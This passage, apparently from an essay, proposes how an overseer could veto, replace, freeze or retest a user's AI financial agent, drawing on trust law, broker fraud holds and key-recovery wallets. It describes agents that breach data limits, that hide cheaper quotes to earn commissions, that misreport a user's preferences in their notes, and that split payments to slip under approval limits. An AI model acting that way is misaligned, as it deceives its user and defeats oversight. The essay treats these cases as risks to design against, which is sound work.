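A veto can turn into a power of direction if the overseer keeps refusing until the agent proposes what the overseer wants. Birt held that protectors exceed their role if they say they will consent only to one particular decision. But he encouraged protectors to explain their concerns, so that trustees could adjust a proposal. Macfarlanes' lawyers ask where the line falls between seeking common ground and "holding a trustee to ransom". A workable rule for Ruth might let the overseer say what is wrong with a proposal, such as a high fee, but not name a product to buy instead. Such a limit may matter more with an agent than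 with a human trustee, because the agent might treat any suggestion as an order.

Economic theory offers some support for a veto. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) models a decision-maker who relies on a better-informed adviser. The adviser prefers some outcomes to others whatever the facts, like a provider that earns a commission on every investment it sells. Of all the rules that give the adviser no reason to lie, the best ones for the decision-maker always result in either an option based on the adviser's report or no change.

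A simple example shows how such a rule can work. Suppose the provider earns 2%, and the overseer approves every $20,000 investment but only one in three $60,000 investments. The provider then expects to earn $400 either way:

0.02 × $20,000 = ⅓ × 0.02 × $60,000 = $400.

It gains nothing by exaggerating how much Ruth should invest. A real overseer can investigate and should not refuse proposals at random. But if proposals with larger commissions get closer scrutiny, the provider has less to gain from pushing them.

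### What the overseer has to see

An overseer who sees more can judge better, but Ruth gives up more privacy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much reviewers need to see. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

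Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The last column of this table applies the displays to Ruth:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time | What Ruth's overseer would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | That the agent wants to make a payment |
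| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | Whom it would pay, and how much |
| User's instructions and full log, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | Everything the agent did beforehand, perhaps including letters it read |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | The same as from the full log |

Most of the improvement came from seeing more information. The gap between the full log and the organised version could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad actions with each display. They only checked actions against instructions, as an overseer with a mandate veto would, so the study does not show how much someone needs to see to judge whether a permitted action is wise.

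Reviewers with more information also refused more good actions, which matters because most real proposals are probably harmless. If 5 out of 100 proposals were bad, then at the study's rates an overseer with the short description would approve about three bad ones and refuse eight good ones. An overseer with the organised version would approve about one bad proposal and refuse 13 or 14 good ones. Ruth can overturn a mistaken refusal, but she may not be able to recover a payment that was approved by mistake.

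A short summary may not be enough for the overseer if the log is kept private. The organised version contained every fact in the log, so its results do not show that a shorter summary would work as well. The overseer would also have to trust whoever wrote the summary. If the agent wrote it, the $700 insurance quote might be missing. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor to record what the agent does, so they did not have to rely on the agent's account. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a summary based on it would still have missed about one in nine. Such a summary also could not list a cheaper quote that the agent had never looked for.

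American trust law limits what a trustee must share. Under the Maine Legislature's *Duty to provide information to trust director or trustee* (2019), a trustee must give an outside director information that is "reasonably related" to both their jobs. According to the official comments, the trustee must volunteer this information as well as answer questions. By this standard, a letter about Ruth's heart condition might be relevant to an investment that pays out for as long as she lives, but not to buying a new washing machine.

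Ruth could apply the same principle by giving different people different access. Ana might get alerts that name the kind of action and its rough size. The professional would get the exact details and an organised summary of each reserved action, and could open related records for, say, two weeks. Ruth should be able to see which records the professional opened. Whoever checks every action against the mandate needs the full log, which is a further reason to give that job to software. However, the company running the software could then hold a detailed record of Ruth's life.

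An overseer with more powers would need to see more. Macfarlanes' lawyers note that protectors who can remove a trustee have to know how the trustee is running the trust in general. Ruth's professional, who can only veto a few reserved actions, doesn't need to see her grocery purchases.

### A $60,000 annuity

Suppose Ruth's agent proposes to put $60,000 into an annuity, a contract under which an insurer takes a lump sum and pays an income for life. In this invented example, the annuity would pay her $4,800 a year, so she would have to live another twelve and a half years to get her money back, ignoring interest. She could not cancel it after the first few weeks.

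The agent sends a notice, which starts the two-week waiting period. An AI reviewer first compares the proposal with Ruth's mandate. If she had told the agent to keep all her savings where she could withdraw them within a month, the reviewer would block the purchase at once, and nobody would need to ask about her health or finances.

But suppose the mandate allows up to $75,000 in "low-risk investments that pay an income". The annuity is below the limit and arguably fits the description. If the reviewer cannot tell whether Ruth meant to include annuities, the system should ask her.

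If she did, the professional considers the merits. An annuity could suit a healthy 74-year-old with $340,000 left over, because the income lasts as long as she lives. It would be poor value for someone seriously ill. If Ruth died after five years, she would have received $24,000, and the other $36,000 would be gone. The professional should consider that Ruth might have needed that money for a nurse. Ana's smaller inheritance is not a reason for a veto. The professional might ask Ana whether her mother has any large expenses coming up, but should be cautious about Ana's opinion of the annuity.

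The professional needs to know whether Ruth is ill, but can ask her instead of reading her medical letters. If she prefers not to answer, the professional would have to decide with less information or leave the decision to her.

The professional also finds that a similar insurer would pay $5,200 a year, and according to the notice, the provider earns a commission on the $4,800 policy. The professional refuses and gives the price as the reason. The agent then proposes the $5,200 annuity. The professional would prefer government bonds but consents because the annuity is a reasonable choice for Ruth. If the professional had refused again, Ruth would have read both sides' reasons and decided. If the annuity had been Ruth's own idea, a refusal would have overruled her, which would need a separate justification.

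The review takes an hour and costs $100, and the extra $400 a year covers that in three months. Software could have compared the two prices for a few cents, so the professional should spend most of the hour on Ruth's health and plans.

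## How could the overseer replace the agent or change its instructions?

A veto stops one bad decision but leaves the same agent in charge. If Ruth's agent kept proposing overpriced annuities, the professional would have to keep refusing them at $100 an hour. A trust protector can often dismiss the trustee or change the terms of the trust, and an overseer would need similar powers to replace the agent or change its instructions.

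### Replacing a trustee who has done nothing wrong

A protector with a power of removal can sometimes replace a trustee without accusing them of anything. In 2026, the Royal Court of Guernsey approved a protector's decision to replace the Guernsey trustees of three family trusts, worth about £192 million, with a trustee in the UK. The purpose was to pay more tax, as the beneficiaries all lived in the UK, and the adults found the offshore trusts embarrassing and wanted to contribute to society there.

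On paper, moving the trusts to the UK was very expensive. Because they paid out very little, they could have grown to £82 billion by 2134 if they had stayed offshore, according to Bedell Cristin's *Royal Court of Guernsey blesses "onshoring" of trusts for non-financial benefit* (2026). That is growth of a little under 6% a year. In the UK, tax and inflation would probably erode the money over the same period.

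The protector, a company, already had the power to make the change, but it asked the court for a "blessing", a ruling that protects a decision from later challenge. The court checked that the protector had the power, had used it in good faith and for a proper purpose, had reached a decision that a reasonable protector could reach, and had not let a conflict of interest distort it. The judge did not have to agree that the change was best.

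Most of the protector's directors had an obvious conflict of interest because they were beneficiaries or the partners of beneficiaries, as the protector's lawyers explain in Ogier's *Guernsey Royal Court blesses decision to onshore trusts to pay more tax* (2026). Two independent directors were therefore responsible for probing the plan at the decisive meeting, and a separate lawyer represented children and unborn descendants from the start. *Protector's decision to onshore trusts to pay more taxes*, by that lawyer's firm, Mourant, describes one weak point. The court assumed that the adults would pass their values on to their children, but accepted that this became harder to predict with each later generation.

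Ruth could use most of this procedure without a judge. Suppose she would rather pay $20 a month for an agent that earns no commission than keep using a free one. The change would cost her $240 a year, before any savings on her purchases, but the Guernsey court accepted that a benefit can be moral or social, and her overseer should too. The overseer should speak to her without Ana present, ask whether a smaller change would satisfy her, and write down the reasons. Her written agreement would then take the place of the court's approval.

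### What it means to remove software

When a trustee leaves, a different person takes over, but an agent is made of several parts, and an overseer could remove some and keep others.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent | New actions | Its access to accounts, and whatever caused the problem |
| Revoking its credentials, the digital keys to Ruth's accounts | Further use of her bank, email and shops | Requests it has already sent |
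| Changing the model | Some of the agent's habits and blind spots | The provider's commissions and hidden instructions |
| Changing the provider | The old provider's control and its cut of each purchase | Possibly the same underlying model, and a new company's interests |

The right choice depends on what went wrong. If the agent has lost an instruction, as OpenClaw did, pausing it and restarting it with the instruction restored may be enough. If it keeps hiding cheaper insurance quotes because its provider earns a commission, Ruth needs a different provider.

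Pausing the agent is a good first response because a pause is easy to reverse. But a stop button that depends on the agent's cooperation may fail when Ruth needs it. Summer Yue, for example, could not stop OpenClaw from a phone. If Ruth's bank cancels the agent's credentials, the agent loses access to her accounts whether or not it cooperates.

The agent may also have passed work to other agents. One might be looking for flights while another negotiates over her car, each with its own access to her email. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a user's original permission should invalidate every credential derived from it, so that nobody has to revoke each agent's access separately. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in isolation, already does part of this. It issues new credentials whenever an agent's enclosure restarts, and the old ones stop working.

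Even complete revocation does not undo what an agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that cancelling an agent's credentials does not cancel a request it has already submitted and cannot recall information it has already sent.

### A safe handover

Suppose the professional finds that Ruth's agent has left cheaper quotes out of three notices, and Ruth agrees to replace it. The agent has just instructed her bank to pay a builder a $3,000 deposit. A $180 electricity bill is due on Monday, and the agent has offered her car to a buyer for $9,000.

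The professional freezes the agent first. An overseer could reasonably have the power to do this alone for up to 72 hours, since waiting for Ruth to answer the phone might harm her more than a short interruption would. Her bank should pay essential bills by automatic debit, so that they are still paid while the agent is frozen.

Next, Ruth or the professional revokes the agent's access at each bank, shop and email account, and checks for helpers. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a user should be able to revoke access without closing the account. It also argues that revocation should stop pending automated work and, where the rules require it, make the company delete the user's data.

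Immediate deletion could destroy the evidence that the agent hid the quotes, so Ruth needs a copy of the log, her instructions and the three notices before the provider erases anything. Encryption could make it harder to get that copy. In the private version of Muse that Meta has promised, only the user would hold the key. If Ruth lost hers, Meta could not read her records to hand them over.

The pending payments need the most care. The electricity bill has not gone out, so the bank can pay it as usual. The deposit has gone out, but the agent's log may not show whether it arrived, and only the bank can confirm that. If the builder appears unpaid, the new agent might send another $3,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a similar failure, in which two agents may each buy an item when the user wanted only one. The solution is for the first agent to reserve the purchase so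 that the second has nothing left to buy. Ruth's new agent should likewise treat the deposit as spent until the bank confirms that it failed. Nobody can unsend the offer on the car, so the new agent has to know about it.

The new agent also needs a record of Ruth's preferences, such as that she hates cruises. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that providers already let users import and export an agent's memory, but a complete copy can pass on the old agent's bad habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and search tasks. The new model tended to adopt the old one's ways of working from its records. When a larger model replaced a small one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. It would have done better still if it had handled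 the earlier tasks itself.

When the small model took over from the larger one, however, it succeeded less often with summaries (14.7%) than with the full history (28.6%), perhaps because the summaries left out useful facts or good examples. A summary is therefore the better choice when Ruth is replacing a bad agent, but not necessarily when a good one is closing down.

The removed agent should not write that summary, because its notes might record "prefers Acme Insurance" when Ruth never expressed a preference and the agent just kept choosing Acme. Another model could prepare a page of facts that separates what Ruth said from what the agent inferred, and Ruth could correct it.

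The replacement agent starts with new credentials and narrow permissions. For the first two weeks, it might read Ruth's bills and suggest payments without making any. It could then pay companies she already uses, up to $500 a month, and take on shopping and investments later. Ruth would lose some convenience for a month or two, which is a reason not to change agents over a single expensive purchase.

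### Guardians who can replace a lost key

Some cryptocurrency wallets already provide a way to transfer control when something goes wrong. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and with many wallets no bank can issue a replacement key. In a "social recovery" wallet, the owner names several guardians in advance. Together they can replace the key, but they have no control over the money in normal use.

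Candide's *Account Recovery* gives the instructions for one such system. A guardian submits a request that names a new key, and other guardians approve it until they reach a threshold, typically two out of three, though an owner could choose three out of five. The owner can then cancel the request during a waiting period. If the owner does nothing, the new key takes over. Some designs also set a final deadline. In privacy-ethereum's *Recovery Lifecycle*, anyone can clear an old request once its deadline has passed, so a forgotten approval does not stay usable for years.

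A threshold protects against both a lost guardian and a dishonest one. Suppose Ruth names five guardians and requires three to agree. If each has a 5% chance of being willing to rob her, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.12%. If each guardian is reachable 80% of the time, at least three will be reachable 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single guardian.

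But three of the five guardians might be Ana, her husband and their son. If those three would always act together, the chance of a successful theft rises from 0.12% to 5%, and the other two guardians can't prevent a theft. Candide recommends that guardians use new, anonymous addresses so that dishonest ones can't find each other, but this would do little to stop relatives who are already in contact.

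Strangers can also attack the guardians. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 77 designs for recovering keys and found that relying on people for recovery creates openings for bribery, coercion and fraud. Only three of the designs came with user studies, and only one with evidence from operational use, so there is little evidence about how guardians behave when a frightened relative, or someone imitating one, asks them to approve a request quickly.

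The waiting period is the last defence, and it has already been useful. A flaw in the wallets of another company, Argent, would have let anyone start a recovery for a wallet that had no guardians. OpenZeppelin's *Argent vulnerability report* explains that the owner would still have had 36 hours to cancel it. But this protects only an owner who reads the warning. If Ruth were in hospital for a month, she could miss even a two-week deadline. A thief with the owner's key might also cancel a genuine recovery, which Argent acknowledges could happen when there is only one guardian.

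Argent makes it easier to lock a wallet than to transfer control of it. Half the guardians must approve a recovery, but any one of them can lock the wallet, which prevents it from making transactions. According to Argent's *A new era for crypto security*, this starts a five-day security period in which the owner can still recover the wallet.

Ruth could use the same split, with one guardian able to freeze the agent and three of five needed to install another. The freeze would have to be short and still let her bills be paid, because any one guardian could abuse it. If each guardian independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of the five is dishonest is about 23%.

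Dishonest guardians can do less harm with an agent than with a wallet. Wallet guardians can make themselves the owners and take everything. Ruth's savings stay in her own name whichever agent she uses, and she could let her guardians choose only from two or three successors she had named. If they conspired, they could impose an agent that she had already considered acceptable and that had narrow permissions.

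### What may a protector rewrite?

Replacing the agent is excessive if the real problem is a badly worded instruction. Missouri has one of the more detailed laws on how far a protector may change a trust document. Under *Powers to direct* (2021), a section of the Missouri Revised Statutes, a protector has only the powers that the document expressly grants. These can include amending the trust for any of four reasons:

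- to obtain favourable tax treatment or respond to changes in tax and state law
- to reflect other legal changes that affect how the trust runs
- to correct errors or ambiguities that might otherwise need a court to interpret them
- to correct a drafting error that defeats the settlor's intent

A settlor can grant much more, including the power to increase or reduce a beneficiary's share, end the trust or move it to another state. Some limits apply whatever the document says. For example, certain trusts let a person receive public benefits only if the trust repays the government after their death, and a protector cannot remove that requirement. Protectors also may not use their powers for their own benefit unless the document allows it.

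Missouri law bars the settlor, the beneficiaries and the serving trustee from being the protector, so Ana, as a beneficiary, could not have been the protector of the trust imagined at the start. Guernsey's court was more willing to accept family members on the protector's board, but only after the independent directors and lawyers had finished their work.

For an AI agent, the most useful part of the Missouri law is the rule that a trust protector has only the powers listed. If a contract let the overseer make "any change in Ruth's interests", Ruth couldn't predict what her agent might be told to do. A list of powers would also let the provider's software reject any amendment outside them.

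### An amendment in the middle of a lawsuit

Even a power to correct ambiguities can decide who wins a dispute. Zaven Minassian, a Florida man, set up a trust to support his wife, Paula, after his death. When she died, whatever was left was to go into a "trust share" for each of his children. He died in 2010, and the children sued Paula, now the trustee, claiming she was mismanaging the money.

Paula replied that the children had no right to sue because they were not beneficiaries of her trust. She argued that it would end when she died and that new trusts would then begin for them. The trial judge found the wording unclear and let the lawsuit continue. Paula then used a power in the trust document to appoint a protector, and chose the lawyer who had drafted it. The lawyer amended the trust to say that the children's money would go into a new trust.

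The trial judge struck out the amendment, but the appeal court restored it. Warner (2014) explained in *Minassian v. Rachins* that the word "share" was ambiguous, that the document let a protector correct ambiguities, and that the lawyer had evidence of what Zaven wanted. The couple's lives had revolved around horse racing and legal gambling, and Zaven had wanted Paula to go on living that way. The lawyer said Zaven had expected the children to sue. If the court had taken the decision away from the protector, it would have overridden Zaven's choice of how to resolve such questions.

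The amendment did not end the lawsuit. The children alleged, among other things, that Paula had wasted the trust's money because of a gambling problem, and they added the lawyer and the law firm as defendants. In 2018 the same appeal court held that the children could sue after all. Taylor (2018) reasoned in *Rachins v. Minassian* that the children would receive whatever remained when Paula died, and that it made no difference that the money would pass through a new trust first.

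The same thing could happen on a smaller scale with an agent. For example, Ruth might tell her agent to insure the house "at a fair price" and complain when it pays $1,100, although the cheapest quote was $700. The provider might then suggest that the overseer clear up the ambiguity by defining a fair price as anything up to 60% above the cheapest quote. The limit would then be $1,120, and the agent would appear to have followed its instructions all along.

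An amendment should therefore never apply to anything the agent has already done or proposed. If the wording is in dispute, Ruth should say what she meant. She can be asked directly, whereas the Florida court had to reconstruct a dead man's wishes from a lawyer's memory.

### Which changes could an overseer make alone?

How much freedom the overseer should have depends on what a mistake would cost Ruth and how easily she could undo it. These rules are a proposal, and the sums are only examples:

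| Change | Example | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correction | Updating an insurer's name after a merger | Overseer alone, with notice to Ruth |
| Tighter limit | Requiring Ruth's approval for payments to strangers above $200 | Overseer alone for 30 days, then only if Ruth agrees |
| Wider limit | Raising the cap on income investments from $75,000 to $120,000 | Ruth |
| Change of purpose | Preserving the savings for Ana instead of spending them on Ruth's comfort | Ruth |

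A correction is technical only if nobody stands to gain or lose from it. Updating the bank details for Ruth's builder is not a technical correction, even if it looks clerical, because swapping the account number on a real bill is an old way to steal a payment. The overseer should check the new details by ringing the builder on a number Ruth already had.

An overseer could also misuse the power to tighten limits. Cutting every limit to zero would in effect remove the agent, and restricting Ruth to a single approved insurer would amount to choosing her insurance. A temporary limit should not affect essential bills or favour a particular seller. If Ruth does not confirm the temporary limit within 30 days, the old one should return.

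Only Ruth should make the other two changes, because they expose her to losses she never accepted or turn the agent toward somebody else's goals. Settlors sometimes let protectors make such changes because a trust can outlast its settlor by generations, but Ruth can decide for herself, at least while she is well.

### When the provider changes the model

The provider can change how the agent behaves by replacing the model, even if Ruth's instructions stay the same. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, describes written instructions as a specification that each model may interpret differently. One model might ask Ruth about any unfamiliar invoice, while its successor might treat a bill for "gutter maintenance" as routine and pay it.

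Such changes can happen without announcement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of Claude models, a piece of database code passed every check one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected that the provider had changed something without announcing it, though a model's output also varies between runs.

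One response is to treat every new version as a new agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that an organisation suspend an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, and reinstate it only after it passes a new set of checks. That may suit a bank, but Ruth's bill-paying would stop with every release, and she would soon look for an agent without an overseer.

Testing the new version before it takes over would be less disruptive. The overseer could keep a fixed set of cases, such as real bills, fake invoices and investments with hidden commissions, and run both versions on them. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for comparing two versions:

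drift = cases in which the two versions choose a different outcome ÷ all cases.

An outcome here means a type of response, such as paying, refusing or asking Ruth. Some differences will be improvements, so the measure only identifies cases that somebody should read. It also misses changes within an outcome, such as when both versions buy insurance but the new one pays $400 more. *RADE* therefore recommends also checking the quality of the answers and adding new cases to the fixed set.

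The overseer also has to allow for chance variation in the agent's answers. An early study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. At a 7% rate, an unchanged agent would differ from itself in about 14 of 200 test cases. Differences in 12 cases (6%) would then be no evidence of a change, while differences in 30 would be hard to explain by chance. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) defines a difference as real only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the original agent. It also recommends comparing decisions with known correct answers, because an agent's own opinion of whether it has changed is weak evidence.

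Testing will usually miss rare failures. If the new version makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions, 200 tests have an 82% chance of missing it. At 60 actions a month, Ruth would have about an even chance of at least one such mistake within a year. Testing therefore complements the veto but can't replace it.

Ruth could not afford such tests alone. If they cost $2,000 for each update, a professional with 1,000 clients on the same agent could run them for $2 per client, but the provider would have to give the professional early access. Ruth's contract could require two weeks' notice of a new model and let her stay on the old one for another 60 days if the tests went badly. Urgent security repairs should be exempt, because keeping a version with a known security flaw may be more dangerous than switching to one that behaves unexpectedly.

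A permanent right to refuse would be much harder to obtain. *AI Assurance* reports that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, and keeping an old model running for a few cautious customers would be expensive. In practice, Ruth could only refuse by leaving, taking her records and her list of facts with her.

### Ruth's agent gets a new model

Suppose her provider announces a new version on June 1. The professional tests both versions on 200 cases, and they behave differently in 29. In 20 of these, the new version only asks more questions. In the other nine, it pays a small invoice from a stranger without asking. One of these invoices is for $900, from a gutter-cleaning company that does not exist. Payments to new people need the professional's consent only above $5,000, so the professional could not have vetoed the $900 payment.

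Removing the agent would be an overreaction, so the professional requires Ruth's approval for any payment above $200 to someone new, and tells her why. She can make the limit permanent, let it lapse, or stay on the old version until mid-August while the provider works on the problem.

Ruth makes it permanent because she rarely pays strangers. A better limit would not have been enough if the provider had refused to let the professional test the new version, or if the agent had started splitting a $900 bill into five payments of $180. In either case, the professional could have frozen the agent that afternoon and helped Ruth choose another.

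## May the overseer ever overrule the user?

A trust protector restrains a trustee, and Ruth's overseer would restrain her agent in much the same way. When the overseer and the agent disagree, Ruth decides. But suppose Ruth tells the agent to send $30,000 to a man she met online two months ago. The agent has understood her correctly, and its provider earns nothing from the payment. An overseer who blocked the payment would be overruling Ruth, and she could not settle the disagreement because she is a party to it.

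Fraud victims often send the money themselves, so an agent that obeyed every instruction from its user would make the theft easier. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing more than $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 59% in a year, according to *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026). The FTC counted $384 million in older adults' losses to romance scams, in which a fraudster feigns affection to get money.

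### Settlors who can still revoke

Ruth can cancel her agent's authority at any time, so she is most like a settlor who has kept the power to revoke a trust. Under trust law, such a settlor can overrule almost everyone.

The main rule is section 603 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted with changes. The version in the Utah Code's *Settlor's powers* (2025) applies while the settlor can revoke the trust and has the mental capacity to do so. During that time, the trustee owes duties only to the settlor, and the settlor controls the other beneficiaries' rights. The trustee may follow the settlor's instruction even if it contradicts the trust document. If Ruth had put her savings into a revocable trust that banned gifts above $5,000, she could still tell the trustee to send $30,000, and Ana would normally have no right to object.

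The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017), the model law behind Maine's rules on vetoes and directions, also protects the settlor's freedom. It generally gives protectors, which it calls "trust directors", the same fiduciary duties as trustees, but section 5 excludes a settlor's powers over a trust to the extent that the settlor can revoke it. According to the official comments, which the Colorado Bar Association (2018) reprints, without this exclusion a settlor who gave orders to her own trustee might count as a trust director and owe duties to her beneficiaries. Ruth would then have had to justify the gift to Ana, although she could have taken all the money back that afternoon.

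If Ruth, as an AI agent's user, has the same standing, an overseer has only the authority over her that she grants. It is still unclear how much authority she can grant, and whether she can take it back when the overseer tries to overrule her.

### How brokers delay suspicious payments

American brokers already delay some payments that their own customers have ordered. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), introduced two rules on such delays in February 2018, after announcing them in *Regulatory Notice 17-11*.

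Rule 4512 requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each customer's account. The broker can call this person if it suspects exploitation or is worried about the customer's health. Like the friend or relative in OpenAI's Trusted Contact, this person has no authority to make decisions.

FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets the broker hold a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone has exploited the customer, is doing so, or is trying to or about to. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who seem unable to protect their own interests because of an impairment. Exploitation includes getting control of a person's money through deception. At 74, Ruth would qualify by age alone, so the broker would not have to judge her state of mind, but it would need grounds for suspecting the man she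 met online.

The broker must tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account what it has done and why within two business days, leaving out anyone it suspects of involvement. It must also start an internal review immediately. The hold lasts up to 15 business days, plus ten more if the review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if the broker has also reported the case to a state authority or a court. That makes 55 business days, or eleven weeks. A state authority or a court can end the hold sooner or extend it.

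Only staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles may place a hold, and the firm must keep a record of their reasons. FINRA's guidance also lets a firm restrict a whole account, provided legitimate payments such as regular bills still go through. Firms don't have to use any of these powers.

### Do the brokers' rules work?

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Among those who had not, 81% did not remember a firm asking them to, and 49% were willing to name one. An overseer's provider could probably get a larger share of users to name a contact by asking during set-up, when Ruth is already deciding which accounts to connect.

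Holds often run out before anyone has established the facts. In a 2020 survey of brokers, 53% said they had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days, then the maximum. 59% of respondents said cases that ran over took 51 to 100 business days on average. FINRA raised the maximum to 55 business days in 2022. In August 2026 it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, to allow 145, or 29 weeks. State investigations of financial exploitation can take more than a year.

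It is much less clear how much money the holds save. FINRA reviewed its rules and concluded that they were "helpful and effective", but it relied on feedback from interested parties, and firms' support for the holds does not show that they prevent losses. FINRA also accepts that holds can make customers miss investments or move their money elsewhere, and says it cannot estimate these costs.

Lawmakers are extending the idea anyway. In November 2026 Congress passed a bill that would let mutual funds delay withdrawals by older or impaired investors for up to 15 business days, and for ten more if the funds confirm exploitation. The bill then needed President Trump's signature. A Georgia bill gives banks and credit unions a similar power, according to Georgia CEO's *New Law Aims to Protect Georgia Seniors from Financial Exploitation* (2026).

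### Should Ruth always prevail?

The simplest answer is to let the overseer warn Ruth but require the agent to pay as soon as she confirms the order. This follows the rule for revocable trusts. Nobody would have to judge whether Ruth is thinking clearly, and a thief with the overseer's password could not lock her out of her own money.

The argument from autonomy is that adults are free to waste their money. Ruth could give $30,000 to a choir or lose it at a racecourse, and nobody would have a right to stop her. A rule that starts at 65 also gives her less freedom than Ana to make the same mistake. FINRA acknowledges that some investors may feel that a hold burdens them more than it protects them. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that Chris Iacovella, head of the trade group the American Securities Association, objects to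 "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong.

Fraud weakens this argument, because a deceived person is not getting what she chose. Ruth wants to pay a friend's hospital bill, and if there is no friend and no hospital, stopping the payment does not frustrate that wish. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 654 (HB 555)* (2026), the state amended its definition of exploitation in 2026 to include scams that lead an eligible adult to send money to a stranger for a promised benefit that never arrives. Such a transfer is not legitimate just because the victim ordered it.

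But this reply only justifies giving Ruth the facts and some time to consider them. If she learns that the man's photograph belongs to someone else and still wants to send the money, she is no longer acting on that false belief. The overseer also cannot be certain that the man is deceiving her, since some people do make real friends online.

A fortnight's delay will not help a user with dementia decide if she cannot remember or weigh what the overseer tells her. She needs someone to decide for her, and an overseer's suspicion about one payment is a poor basis for choosing that person.

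### Can Ruth bind her later self?

Ruth could try to settle the matter while she is calm by writing a rule into her agent's mandate: "Never send more than $5,000 to anyone I haven't met, whatever I tell you later." Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

Some people with bipolar disorder make such arrangements about their treatment. While they are well, they sign an advance directive asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. They often know from experience how an episode changes their judgement and what they tend to regret afterwards.

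Advance directives for dementia are more controversial. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier, competent wishes should govern their care, even if they now seem content with something else, because those wishes express how they wanted their whole life to go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that people cannot foresee what will matter to them once they have dementia, and that carers should attend to the patient's current interests. Dworkin's view would favour holding Ruth to her $5,000 limit if she developed dementia. Dresser's would leave room for an exception if a larger gift now made her happy and she could afford it.

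Neither argument gives much support to a limit that binds Ruth while she is still competent. She has probably never been through a romance scam, so she would be guessing about her future state of mind. She might also know more later, for instance if she has flown out and met the man.

Trust law lets people bind themselves. Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, quotes an official comment that a revocable trust stays revocable until the settlor dies or gives up the power to revoke. The Utah Code also provides for trusts that a settlor can revoke only together with another person. Some brokers put holds into the contracts customers sign when they open an account, so those customers have already agreed to a delay by the time anyone suspects fraud.

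A permanent lock on Ruth's agent would have some of the rigidity of an irrevocable trust, but no trustee who owed her duties. A limit she could lift after a wait is easier to defend. She could tighten it immediately, but loosening it would take ten business days, so her earlier choice could delay her later one but not prevent it.

### Delay without a final refusal

Under the same principle, the overseer could hold a payment for a fixed period. The agent would then follow Ruth's instructions unless a court or public authority had intervened. Brokers do something similar, but the overseer needs less time because the hold is meant to let it talk to Ruth. FINRA has proposed a shorter hold for suspected fraud against any adult customer. It suggested five business days in January 2026 and raised this to ten in August, partly to give firms time to reach customers and perhaps meet them in person.

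| | Brokers under Rule 2165 | Suggestion for Ruth's overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Customers aged 65 and over, and impaired adults | Any user who agreed to holds in advance |
| Grounds | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer | The same, with reasons in writing |
| Who hears about it | Authorised account users and the trusted contact within two business days, except suspects | Ruth at once and Ana within a day, unless Ana is a suspect |
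| Longest hold | 55 business days, unless an authority extends it | 10 business days, once for each payment |
| What happens next | The hold ends | The agent pays if Ruth still wants it to |

A rough calculation shows why a short delay can be worthwhile even when the overseer is unsure. **The figures are assumptions.** Suppose that, if the man is a fraud, a hold persuades Ruth to cancel one time in three, which saves $10,000 on average. If he is genuine, the delay costs her $500 in inconvenience. The hold breaks even when the chance of fraud, p, satisfies

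p × $10,000 = (1 − p) × $500,

which gives p = 4.8%.

But an overseer who held every payment with a 5% chance of fraud would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Ruth would have to explain her friendships to a stranger repeatedly, and the $500 doesn't include the insult she might feel. The overseer should therefore need specific signs of fraud before holding a payment, such as a recipient whose name does not match the account. If conversations persuaded only one victim in ten, the break-even chance of fraud would rise to about 14%.

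Ruth must also not be able to end a hold by dismissing the overseer, since any competent scammer would tell her to do that. She could dismiss the overseer at any time, but a hold already in place would still last its full ten days. She would have to agree to this when she appointed the overseer, so even a system based on delay involves a small Ulysses contract.

### When Ruth can no longer decide

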